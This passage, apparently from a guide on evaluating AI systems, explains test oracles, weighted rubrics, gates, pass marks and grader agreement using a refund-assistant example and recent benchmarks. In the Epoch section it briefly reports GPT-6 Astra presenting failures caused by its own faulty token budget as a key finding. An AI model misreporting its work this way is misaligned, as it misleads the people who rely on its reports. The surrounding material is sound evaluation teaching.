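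Embeddings also depend heavily on wording, although they were meant to solve this problem by measuring meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a check in a working system that was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction's meaning had changed, which it judged by a cosine similarity below 0.60. The check caught none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites it was given. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608.

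A stricter threshold would not have fixed the check. The 56 harmful rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of harmful ones caught, so guessing gives 0.5. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed. The second weakness matters for the shop, because an answer that replaces 30 days with 60 contains that kind of error.

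Frias attributes the failures to how people write. A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing a word or two, but replaces most of the words when restating it faithfully. In his test sentences, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original and full restatements about 0.06, much like the refund sentences above.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) also shows that a similarity score can miss a change in meaning. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about additional funding gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives a higher score of 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that similarity scores mainly reflect topic and leave out negation, although developers use them to grade the answers of language models. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval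 Generalization* (2026) points out that swapped roles are also a problem. "The shop pays the customer" and "the customer pays the shop" contain the same words but have different meanings.

Embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79–90% of pairs. But the best threshold depended on the amount of overlap, which a fixed threshold can't adjust for. Frias also tried a threshold that did adjust for overlap, and tested it on sentences that weren't used to set it. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the project's own test sentences but 0.53 on a set written without sight of them. The study is small, with 10 pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, labels from one person and a single working system. But it still shows that a high similarity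 score is poor evidence of a correct refund answer.

### When the output is a series of actions

An assistant that uses tools might open a stranger's order by mistake, then tell the customer the right thing and refund the right amount. A test of the final text can't catch that mistake. Barr and colleagues' survey defines a test oracle broadly enough to cover it, since an oracle can check anything the tester can observe, including the state of a database or the time a program takes.

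*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes correctness for such agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". What counts as acceptable can also depend on the user, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question. In the notation above, *G*(*x*) has many members, and *x* must include the user's role.

The word "distributional" also covers how often the system's outputs fall inside the set, which the set itself doesn't specify. In the earlier example of 199 right replies and one wrong one, the oracle passes or fails each run separately, but judging the system requires the results of all 200. Barr and colleagues also describe a probabilistic oracle, which replaces pass or fail with a number between 0 and 1 that expresses uncertainty about whether one output is acceptable. This differs from the 199 out of 200, which describes how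 often the system was right. A tester who confuses the two could mistake 99.5% certainty that one reply is right for evidence that the system is right 99.5% of the time.

### What a verdict rests on

Two equality tests can look the same but deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose the refund function contains the `<` error and two testers write a case for day 30. One reads the policy and expects 80. The other runs the function, sees 0 and writes `assert refund_amount(80, 30) == 0`. The second test passes while the bug is there and will fail when somebody fixes it.

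The main question about any oracle, according to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), is what a tester would cite to defend its verdict. The paper reviews 83 studies in which language models help to test software. It excludes tests of language models themselves, but the question applies there too. The largest group, 35 studies, relied on a written description of what the program should do. Another 17 relied on the existing code or its tests, and 17 relied only on what the model had learned in training. The rest used criteria supplied by people (seven), another implementation (five) or an earlier version (two).

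Mughal and Bilal separate the source of a verdict's authority from the mechanism that computes the verdict. A language model that judges refund replies may be given the shop's policy, or it may rely on a rough generalization about how shops treat refunds. Both setups count as "LLM as a judge", but only the first produces a verdict that someone can defend by pointing to the policy. The ranking of sources rests on a conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and Mughal and Bilal accept that a bad specification can be worse than a well-tested program.

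Automatically written tests make the problem more common. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to write tests that check for what a program does instead of what it should do. Developers often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run, and the test that expects 0 on day 30 does well on both.

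In Mughal and Bilal's review, 38 studies reported oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, and only 11 reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. These counts may partly reflect which problems people notice and report. The true imbalance may well be larger, because people notice a test that wrongly fails the same day, while one that wrongly passes can go unnoticed for years.

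### When the oracle itself is broken

An oracle is usually software, and it can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and an agent serves it with tools. The oracle checks that the database ends in the state the correct actions would have produced, and that the agent's messages contain certain required strings. It doesn't compare the agent's wording with a stored reply.

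To work out the correct final state, the oracle resets the database, carries out the correct actions and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the program records the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's evaluation software scored each conversation again after it had ended. By then the database held the correct final state, so the software was comparing that state with itself.

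The recorded success rate over 4,320 conversations was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database. The correction lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first.

Testers can look for such faults by giving the oracle outputs they already know should pass or fail. Chen also planted defects in the evaluation software, and eight checks found 54 of the 57 that could be distinguished from normal behaviour. None of the checks detected when the comparison of numbers had become too lenient, which would let an invented 50-cent fee through.

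Frias recommends testing similarity checks with pairs of sentences that have similar wording but different meanings, and with pairs that express the same meaning in different words. He inspected the tests for four software components, and none included a case in which similar wording hid an opposite meaning. The shop can start with the examples it already has. Any oracle for the headphones question should accept replies A and B, and reject both reply C and "Refunds are available after 30 days."

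## How a rubric defines and scores good enough

When a rubric serves as the oracle, a grader (a person, a program or another language model) checks each reply against its criteria and accepts the reply if it meets enough of them. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement and say that a grader should be able to check each criterion separately and with reproducible results.

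### The parts of a rubric

Suppose the shop writes this rubric for replies to refund questions:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the 30-day limit | 5 |
| Explains how to apply for a refund | 3 |
| Is courteous | 1 |
| Promises a refund outside the policy | −2 |

Each row is a criterion, a feature that a reply either has or lacks. The points reflect how much the shop cares about that criterion, and negative points penalize something a reply shouldn't do. The scale is the set of verdicts a grader can give on one criterion, here yes or no. The pass mark, which the shop sets at 0.75, is the lowest score that counts as good enough.

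To compute the score, let *w* be the points for a criterion and let *v* be 1 if the reply has that feature and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (sum of *w* × *v* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive *w*)

The divisor is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, which leaves out the penalty because a perfect reply doesn't incur one. Dividing by this maximum means a perfect reply always scores 1, so the tester can compare replies to questions with rubrics of different lengths. In the notation of the previous section, the accepted set *A*(*x*) now contains every reply that scores at least 0.75.

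The formula can give a negative number. A rude reply that only promises forbidden money scores −2/9. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper describing open-source software for grading with rubrics, replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, it starts the score at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points that the reply incurs.

When a grader can't tell whether a reply meets a criterion, the software lets them answer "cannot assess". The tester then has to choose whether to leave the criterion out, which shrinks the divisor, or count it as zero, which keeps the divisor at 9. If a reply earns 6 points and the grader can't assess the 3-point criterion on how to apply, the reply scores 6/6 when the tester leaves the criterion out and 6/9 when the tester counts it as zero.

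### A false promise that passes

The headphones from the earlier examples are 40 days old, so the right answer is still no. The shop now scores replies A, B and C, together with a new one:

- Reply D: "Thanks for asking! Our limit is 30 days from purchase, but I'll make an exception for you. Send us your order number and we'll refund the headphones."

| | Limit (5) | How to apply (3) | Courteous (1) | False promise (−2) | Score | Result |
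|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (correct) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6/9 = 0.67 | fail |
| Reply B (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 | fail |
| Reply C (wrong) | 5 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4/9 = 0.44 | fail |
| Reply D (wrong) | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 7/9 = 0.78 | pass |

Only reply D passes, and it promises money that the policy does not allow. Changing the pass mark would not help, because any mark low enough for A to pass would also let D pass.

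Reply D passes because points are interchangeable. It loses 2 points for the promise but earns 9 for other things, and the total doesn't show where the points came from. Testers call this compensation between criteria. It often does no harm, since a slightly curt reply that explains everything well is still useful. But politeness doesn't make up for a written promise of a refund that the customer never receives.

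The points and the pass mark also determine which criteria a reply can fail and still pass overall. At a pass mark of 0.75, a reply needs 6.75 of the 9 points, so it can lose at most 2.25. A reply that doesn't explain how to apply loses 3 points and always fails. A reply that makes a false promise loses 2, so it still passes if it meets every other criterion. When the shop chose the points, nobody intended to make instructions compulsory and honesty about money optional.

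A larger penalty can make reply D fail, but it may stop working when someone adds points to the rubric. For a pass mark *m* and a maximum of *W* points, a penalty fails every reply that incurs it only if it is larger than (1 − *m*) × *W*, which is 2.25 here. A penalty of 3 would bring reply D down to 6/9, which fails. But suppose a colleague later adds 4 points for suggesting a repair, and the assistant adds that suggestion to reply D. The reply now has 10 of 13 points, or 0.77, and passes again with the same penalty.

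### Criteria that nothing can offset

A gate avoids this problem because it is a requirement separate from the summed score. A reply that fails the gate is rejected, whatever its score. With one gate, a reply to the shop's customer passes if it promises no refund outside the policy and scores at least 0.75. Replies C and D now fail, no matter how many criteria the shop adds.

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, tested AI models on 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the model's work met every critical and important criterion, no matter how well it did on the optional ones.

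Such a rule becomes stricter as the list of gates grows. If a model meets each gate 95% of the time, and failures on different gates are independent, it passes all ten gates on about 60% of jobs and all twenty on about 36%. A grader's mistake on a gate also reverses the verdict, while a mistake on a one-point criterion usually doesn't affect it. The shop should therefore reserve gates for failures that no other quality could excuse, such as making a false promise or disclosing another customer's order, and can leave courtesy in the summed score.

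The gate fixes only half of the shop's problem. It rejects the two wrong replies, but A and B are correct and still fail.

### General rubrics and rubrics for one case

Reply A lost 3 points for not explaining how to apply for a refund, to a customer who can't have one. The criterion makes sense for a 12-day-old order and none at all for the headphones. The shop wrote one general rubric for every refund question, and general criteria fit some cases badly. A rubric for this case alone might look like this:

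| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Refuses the refund | 5 |
| Gives a true reason | 3 |
| States that the limit is 30 days from purchase | 1 |
| Is courteous | 1 |
| Promises no refund outside the policy | gate |

Reply A now scores 10/10. Reply B scores 9/10 because it doesn't state the limit. C scores 1/10 and D scores 2/10, and both also fail the gate. The gate is still needed because a reply could refuse politely, give the right reason and limit, and then add that a colleague will pay the money on Monday. Without the gate, that reply would score 10/10.

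The new wording of the limit also matters because, under the old wording, "States the 30-day limit", reply C earned 5 points despite counting from delivery. A criterion should include whatever the grader needs to know to reject likely mistakes.

Case-specific rubrics seem to work better than generic ones in studies that compare them. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Pathak and others that rubrics written for a particular programming question far outperformed generic ones for grading code. Their survey also reports that detailed rubrics can make code grading worse when they bring in irrelevant criteria, much as the criterion about how to apply did in the headphones example.

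The drawback is the work of writing and updating the criteria. A test suite of 200 refund questions with five criteria each needs 1,000 in total, and somebody has to revise them when the policy changes. The shop can save some of this work by using the same gate and courtesy criterion in every case and writing only the rest separately.

Criteria can also cover what the assistant does before it replies. Chen and colleagues call this a process-level rubric. The shop might require the assistant to look up the order before it decides on a refund. If the assistant had believed the customer's "40 days" without checking, Reply A would be correct by luck.

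### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations about health. Arora and colleagues, who built it, had 262 physicians write the 48,562 criteria, an average of almost ten per conversation. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. A second model then grades that reply by answering yes or no to each criterion for that conversation.

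Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm, and the rubric has four criteria: tells the user to call an ambulance (10), asks about other symptoms (6), uses plain language (4) and suggests waiting until morning (−9). A reply that asks about other symptoms in plain language but advises waiting, with no mention of an ambulance, scores (6 + 4 − 9) ÷ 20 = 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as for the shop's first rubric, but the bad advice here loses nearly as many points as the best advice gains. A heavy penalty makes it harder for a reply's strengths to offset bad advice but doesn't prevent it. A reply that met all four criteria, recommending both the ambulance and the wait, would score 0.55.

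A model's overall score is its average score across all conversations. HealthBench limits only this average to the range from 0 to 1, so a single reply can have a negative score. Rao and Callison-Burch limit each reply's score instead. If one reply scores −0.5 and another scores 1, the average is 0.25 under HealthBench's rule and 0.5 under theirs. Raising negative scores to 0 gives a dangerous reply the same score as a useless one.

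HealthBench scores models so they can be compared, but it sets no pass mark. A clinic deciding whether a model is good enough for its patients would have to add its own pass mark and gates.

### Writing the criteria

Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, describe in detail how they wrote such rubrics. They object that HealthBench relies on synthetic questions and covers medicine too broadly, so they used 282 real questions from a help line for pancreatic cancer. Their 3,130 criteria came from a process with four stages:

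1. Two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) independently wrote a rubric for each question, after reading sample answers from four models.
2. Two AI graders scored the sample answers with each rubric. If their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a model reworded the rubric, because a clear rubric should lead different graders to similar scores.
3. A model merged the two fellows' rubrics, combining criteria with the same meaning and keeping those that only one fellow had thought of.
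4. A third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each deserved.

The second stage also included a check that larger models generally scored at least as well as smaller ones from the same family. That check is debatable because it assumes part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Comparing two graders is easier to defend and takes few enough resources for a small team to copy.

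Even a careful rubric writer can't list every possible mistake. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy, an error a rubric can easily miss. Zhao and colleagues therefore broke each answer into single factual statements and had two models with web access check them. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of the 22 models, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other OpenAI models in the test. GPT-4o made them in only 6% of its answers. Most of the criteria give points for content an answer should include, so a long, thorough answer can score well despite an error nobody anticipated. The shop's gate has the same limit. It covers false promises about refunds, but a reply that invents a two-year warranty would pass.

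Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write rubrics from the guidelines and sample answers the fellows had received. The models ranked in much the same order as before, but scored 17.9 points higher on average. AI-written rubrics may therefore be adequate for deciding which of two models is better. But it is unsafe to combine them with a pass mark set for other rubrics, because a system that scored 65% under the doctors' rubrics might score over 80% under GPT-5's.

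### One overall judgment or many small ones

A grader could also give the whole reply a single mark, which Chen and colleagues call holistic grading. In analytic grading, the grader scores dimensions such as accuracy and tone separately. Atomic grading reduces each criterion to one yes/no question, as HealthBench does.

Separate criteria help a developer see why a reply failed. A holistic mark of 0.6 doesn't identify the problem, but a developer who knows that the reply gave no reason for its refusal can fix the prompt. Separate verdicts also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. The friendly tone of reply D might well sway a hurried grader in this way. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the grading model in a separate request, so that its verdict on courtesy can't influence its verdict on the promise.

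The argument for holistic grading is that some qualities of an answer can't be judged by scoring its parts separately. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang in which graders who gave one overall judgment using a detailed rubric did better than graders who answered atomic questions. The tasks required complete answers, and splitting the judgment into small questions made it harder to notice what was missing.

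Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reached a similar view after trying detailed rubrics on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and games. They found that work could "technically satisfy rubric elements yet fail professional standards", especially in design, so they replaced the rubrics with a single comparison to a professional's work. Upwork kept its rubrics but, according to People Managing People, restricted its test to fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope. Both decisions suggest that rubrics suit jobs whose requirements someone can write down beforehand. That is true of refund replies but only partly true of the shop's report on why customers return headphones.

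### Yes/no questions and graded scales

Courtesy comes in degrees, and a yes/no criterion can't record them. The formula also works with a graded scale if each level has a value from 0 to 1. A rude reply might get 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a warm one 1, and the software multiplies that value by the criterion's points. But two graders may disagree about where neutral ends and warm begins.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often a grading model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the reference verdict on 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, but only 38–58% of the time on four graded criteria, including helpfulness. On those four, it was within one level of the reference 85–93% of the time.

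The gap overstates the advantage of yes/no questions, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with several. On measures that correct for chance, naturalness, a graded criterion, scored 0.72 and factual accuracy, the yes/no criterion, scored 0.64, but the two figures use different corrections and aren't strictly comparable. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to rank the formats because they tested only one yes/no criterion.

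When a score is close to the pass mark, a grader who is off by one level can change whether the output passes. Suppose a criterion worth 5 of 9 points has five evenly spaced levels. Being off by one level changes the score by 1.25/9, or 0.14, which is enough to turn a 0.70 into a 0.84. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Mallinar and others split graded scales into precise yes/no questions and found that graders agreed with one another significantly more often.

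If a tester uses a numerical scale, its range makes some difference. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models mark the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human mark and the average model mark with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the marks are identical.

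| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall but not on every task, and the result for each task is based on only 25 items. The kind of task mattered far more than the scale. Whichever scale they used, humans and models agreed closely on whether two sentences mean the same thing and poorly on whether a chat reply is good. Graders could give fractions on all three scales, so the experiment doesn't show whether six levels work better than eleven.

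The same model also marked the same chat replies differently when only the scale changed. A tester who switches from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale therefore needs to set a new pass mark from freshly graded examples, rather than double the old one.

### Where the pass mark comes from

Nothing so far justifies the shop's pass mark of 0.75. It sounds demanding but reasonable, and testers probably choose many pass marks for that reason. A tester has three better ways to choose one.

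One way to define good enough is to require the output to do everything it has to do. Upwork's rule works this way, because a client would send back a job that failed one important criterion. This method needs no percentage, but it depends entirely on the list of criteria. Good work can fail if the list includes things that don't matter, as happened with reply A, and bad work can pass if the list omits something that does.

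Another is to compare the output with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects, most of which somebody had already done for pay. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

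1. It satisfies the brief less well or is much worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and its overall quality is better than the freelancer's.

The automation rate is the share of projects with verdict 2 or 3. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. The freelancers' work hasn't changed, so if the evaluators have stayed equally strict, the rise should reflect better agents rather than an easier standard.

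Scale AI analysed the failures from 2025 and found that 45.6% fell short of what a client would accept from a professional, while 35.7% included incomplete or damaged files. A simple checklist would catch an empty folder, but recognising the larger group of failures required someone who knew what professional work looks like.

The shop could use this method by having experienced staff answer the same test questions and having graders score the replies without knowing which came from the assistant. The staff's scores would also test the rubric. If good employees average 0.67, the rubric or the pass mark is probably wrong. The method's weakness is that professionals make mistakes too, so an assistant can meet a standard of "no worse than our staff" while making the same mistakes.

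The remaining way is to work out what errors cost. Suppose the shop's software scores each reply before sending it and passes rejected ones to an employee, at $4 each. A bad reply that reaches a customer costs $80 on average. If a reply has probability *p* of being bad, sending it costs $80*p* on average, so sending it is cheaper than passing it to the employee only when *p* is below 4/80, or 5%.

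To turn this into a pass mark, staff read a sample of replies at each score and count the bad ones. Suppose they find these shares:

| Score | Bad replies |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 12% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2% |

The pass mark should then be 0.9 rather than the original 0.75. If a bad reply cost $800 instead, the limit would fall to 0.5%, and even the highest scores would not be safe enough. The shop would then need a gate for that kind of error, or a person to read every reply.

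This method needs the most data, but it also tests whether the score separates good replies from bad ones. If bad replies were just as common above 0.9 as below 0.8, no pass mark would be useful. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which criteria tied to users' trust predicted how many users became customers, while criteria about technical ability didn't. Even when a rubric's criteria are sensible and graders apply them faithfully, the total may not predict what the tester cares about.

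### An average of 65% with no task passed

A pass mark applies to one piece of work at a time, while published results are often averages. Suppose two assistants each answer ten questions with a pass mark of 0.75. The first scores 0.70 on every question. The second scores 1 on six questions and 0.25 on four. Both average 0.70, but the first passes none of the questions and the second passes six.

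The research group Epoch AI came across this difference when it tested models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task, without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each averaging 65%.

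Epoch's pass mark is 100%, the score at which it would hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that "a 65% score is still a failed task", and that a manager would have rejected or sent back all of these outputs from an employee. They warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier criteria.

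One of their examples shows that compensation can hide a serious fault in the average score of a research report, as it can with a refund reply. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like this might meet most of a rubric's criteria, including a clear question, working code and tidy charts, and still be worthless because its main conclusion is false.

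The November round tested newer models and had the same outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether that work was good enough depended on whether it was meant to replace an employee's or a contractor's.

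The lack of passes is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A benchmark that drops the tasks models can do will tend to show them failing the rest. This doesn't make the verdict on the remaining tasks wrong, but failing all of them doesn't mean that models can do none of Epoch's work.

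The average score helps the shop notice when a new prompt has made replies slightly better or worse, because it changes even when no reply crosses the pass mark. The pass rate is the better guide to whether customers can rely on the assistant, because each customer receives one reply, not the average.

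## Whether rubric scores can be trusted

The comparison `refund_amount(80, 12) == 80` never misjudges whether two numbers are equal. A grader who decides whether a reply gives a true reason or sounds courteous does make mistakes, and the scores and pass rates in the previous section ignored them. Suppose the shop now has a language model grade its assistant's replies. Whether it can rely on the results depends on three properties:

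- Consistency: the grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same reply again.
- Agreement: the grader's verdicts match those of experts who apply the same criteria.
- Validity: the rubric measures what the shop cares about, which is whether customers get correct and useful answers.

A grader can be perfectly consistent but useless if it accepts every reply. Even one that agrees with experts on every criterion can still pass reply D, because the shop's first rubric gave that false promise 7 of 9 points even with every criterion judged correctly.

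### Measuring agreement

To check the grader, the shop's staff read 200 replies and decide which are good. The model then grades the same replies.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Bad replies | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The grader and the staff agree on 175 replies, or 87.5%. That sounds high, but a grader that accepted everything would agree with the staff on 70%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

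κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.875. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is how often staff and the grader would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Staff accept 70% of replies and the grader accepts 75.5%, so they would both accept 0.70 × 0.755 = 52.85% and both reject 0.30 × 0.245 = 7.35%, which makes *p*ₑ 60.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.602) ÷ (1 − 0.602) = 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that accepts everything.

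Macro-F1 is another common measure. For each verdict, the tester doubles the number of replies on which the staff and the grader both gave it, then divides by the number of times the staff gave it plus the number of times the grader did. This gives 2 × 133 ÷ (140 + 151) = 0.91 for acceptance and 2 × 42 ÷ (60 + 49) = 0.77 for rejection. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.84. Because both verdicts count equally, a grader can't make up for poor results on the rarer verdict with good results on the common one. The grader that accepts everything scores only 0.41.

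Neither measure shows which kind of mistake is more common. A grader that accepted 7 bad replies and rejected 18 good ones would have a similar kappa, 0.72, but would do far less harm to the shop's customers.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

Model graders have become very consistent. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. All five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on writing rubrics automatically, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, even at temperature 1.

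The two graders look almost equally good until somebody compares them with people:

| | Kappa between repeated runs | Kappa with human graders | F1 with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 0.983 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | 0.943 | 0.581 | 0.802 |

The second grader gives the same verdict nearly every time, but it agrees with experts less than the shop's imaginary grader does. Some of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since Tkachenko and colleagues used professional questions. When people without the relevant expertise regraded 367 of the criteria, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini on the same criteria.

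Testers often run a grader several times and take the majority verdict. This removes mistakes that vary from run to run, but these graders rarely make that kind of mistake. If a grader misreads "30 days from delivery" as correct, it will probably accept reply C in all five runs.

Having a different model grade the same answers is a better check than rerunning the same model. Raghavendra and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.739 to 0.837, well below the 0.983 for one model's repeated runs. But different models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace a sample graded by people who know the subject.

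### When experts disagree

Agreement with experts is a clear standard only if the experts agree with one another. For HealthBench, doctors also judged whether particular replies met particular criteria, so that OpenAI could check its grading model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these 60,896 judgements, which 186 doctors made on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

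In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two doctors gave a judgement. When they disagreed, a grader could match only one of them, so even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of the individual judgements. OpenAI's grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors roughly as well as doctors agreed with one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas then broke down the variation in the doctors' verdicts by source. Differences in how strict the doctors are account for 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the case.

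That last figure, 81.8%, is not a measure of disagreement, because the statistical model has no separate term for the reply and so the figure includes differences between good and bad replies on which the doctors agreed. It also includes random variation in each doctor's judgement, which nobody could measure because no doctor graded the same case twice. Such variation can be large. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

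Their most useful finding for testers concerns missing information. Doctors had separately sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involve:

| Kind of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

True medical uncertainty didn't affect the odds of a dispute, perhaps because doctors can agree that a reply handles an open question properly, but missing context more than doubled them. The same could happen at the shop if a test question is only "Can I return my headphones?" One employee might accept a reply that gives the 30-day limit, while another thinks the assistant should have asked for the purchase date. The shop can settle this by adding an order record to the test case, or a criterion for what the assistant should do without one.

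This remedy has a limited effect, because the type of uncertainty explains about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagree, and they still disagreed on 13.2% of cases in the clearest conversations. Rewriting the criteria also has limits, since the choice of criterion explains only 3.6–6.9% of that variation.

How to settle the remaining disputes depends on whether anyone has the authority to decide what is correct. If two employees read the shop's refund policy differently, they can ask the person responsible for it and record the answer. Few medical questions have someone with that authority. A majority vote produces a single answer, but it needs at least three experts and gives the same result for a 3–2 split as for a 5–0 one. Recording the split keeps that information but leaves open whether the reply passes.

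A practical compromise, which Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest, is to report results separately for cases where the experts agree and cases where they don't. A grader that contradicts experts who all agree is probably wrong. When the experts disagree, a pass may depend on which expert's judgment the grader matches, and the tester should know how many passes are of this kind. For a gate, the shop could be stricter and reject any reply that even one expert considers a false promise.

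### How grader errors change a pass rate

The shop's grader accepts 95% of good replies (133 of 140) and 30% of bad ones (18 of 60). Suppose the shop wants at least 75% of replies to be good, and only 70% are. The grader will report a pass rate of:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.090 = 75.5%

The assistant therefore appears to meet the threshold when it actually falls five percentage points short. Grading more replies would make the measured score more precise but would not correct this error.

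With these error rates, the grader overstates quality when fewer than about 86% of replies are good. Above that it understates quality, because the 5% of good replies it wrongly rejects outnumber the bad replies it wrongly accepts. If 95% of replies were good, the reported figure would be 91.8%. The errors also make improvements look smaller, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 6.5.

If the shop knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards. Let *r* be the reported pass rate, *a* the share of good replies that the grader accepts and *b* the share of bad replies that it accepts:

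corrected rate = (*r* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

In this example, that gives (0.755 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.70. If *a* equals *b*, the formula divides by zero, because such a grader's verdicts contain no information about quality.

The shop has only estimates of *a* and *b*, from the 200 replies its staff read. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the usual practice of publishing the grader's raw rate with no statement of uncertainty. For the corrected rate *t*, the standard error is approximately:

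√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*a* − *b*)

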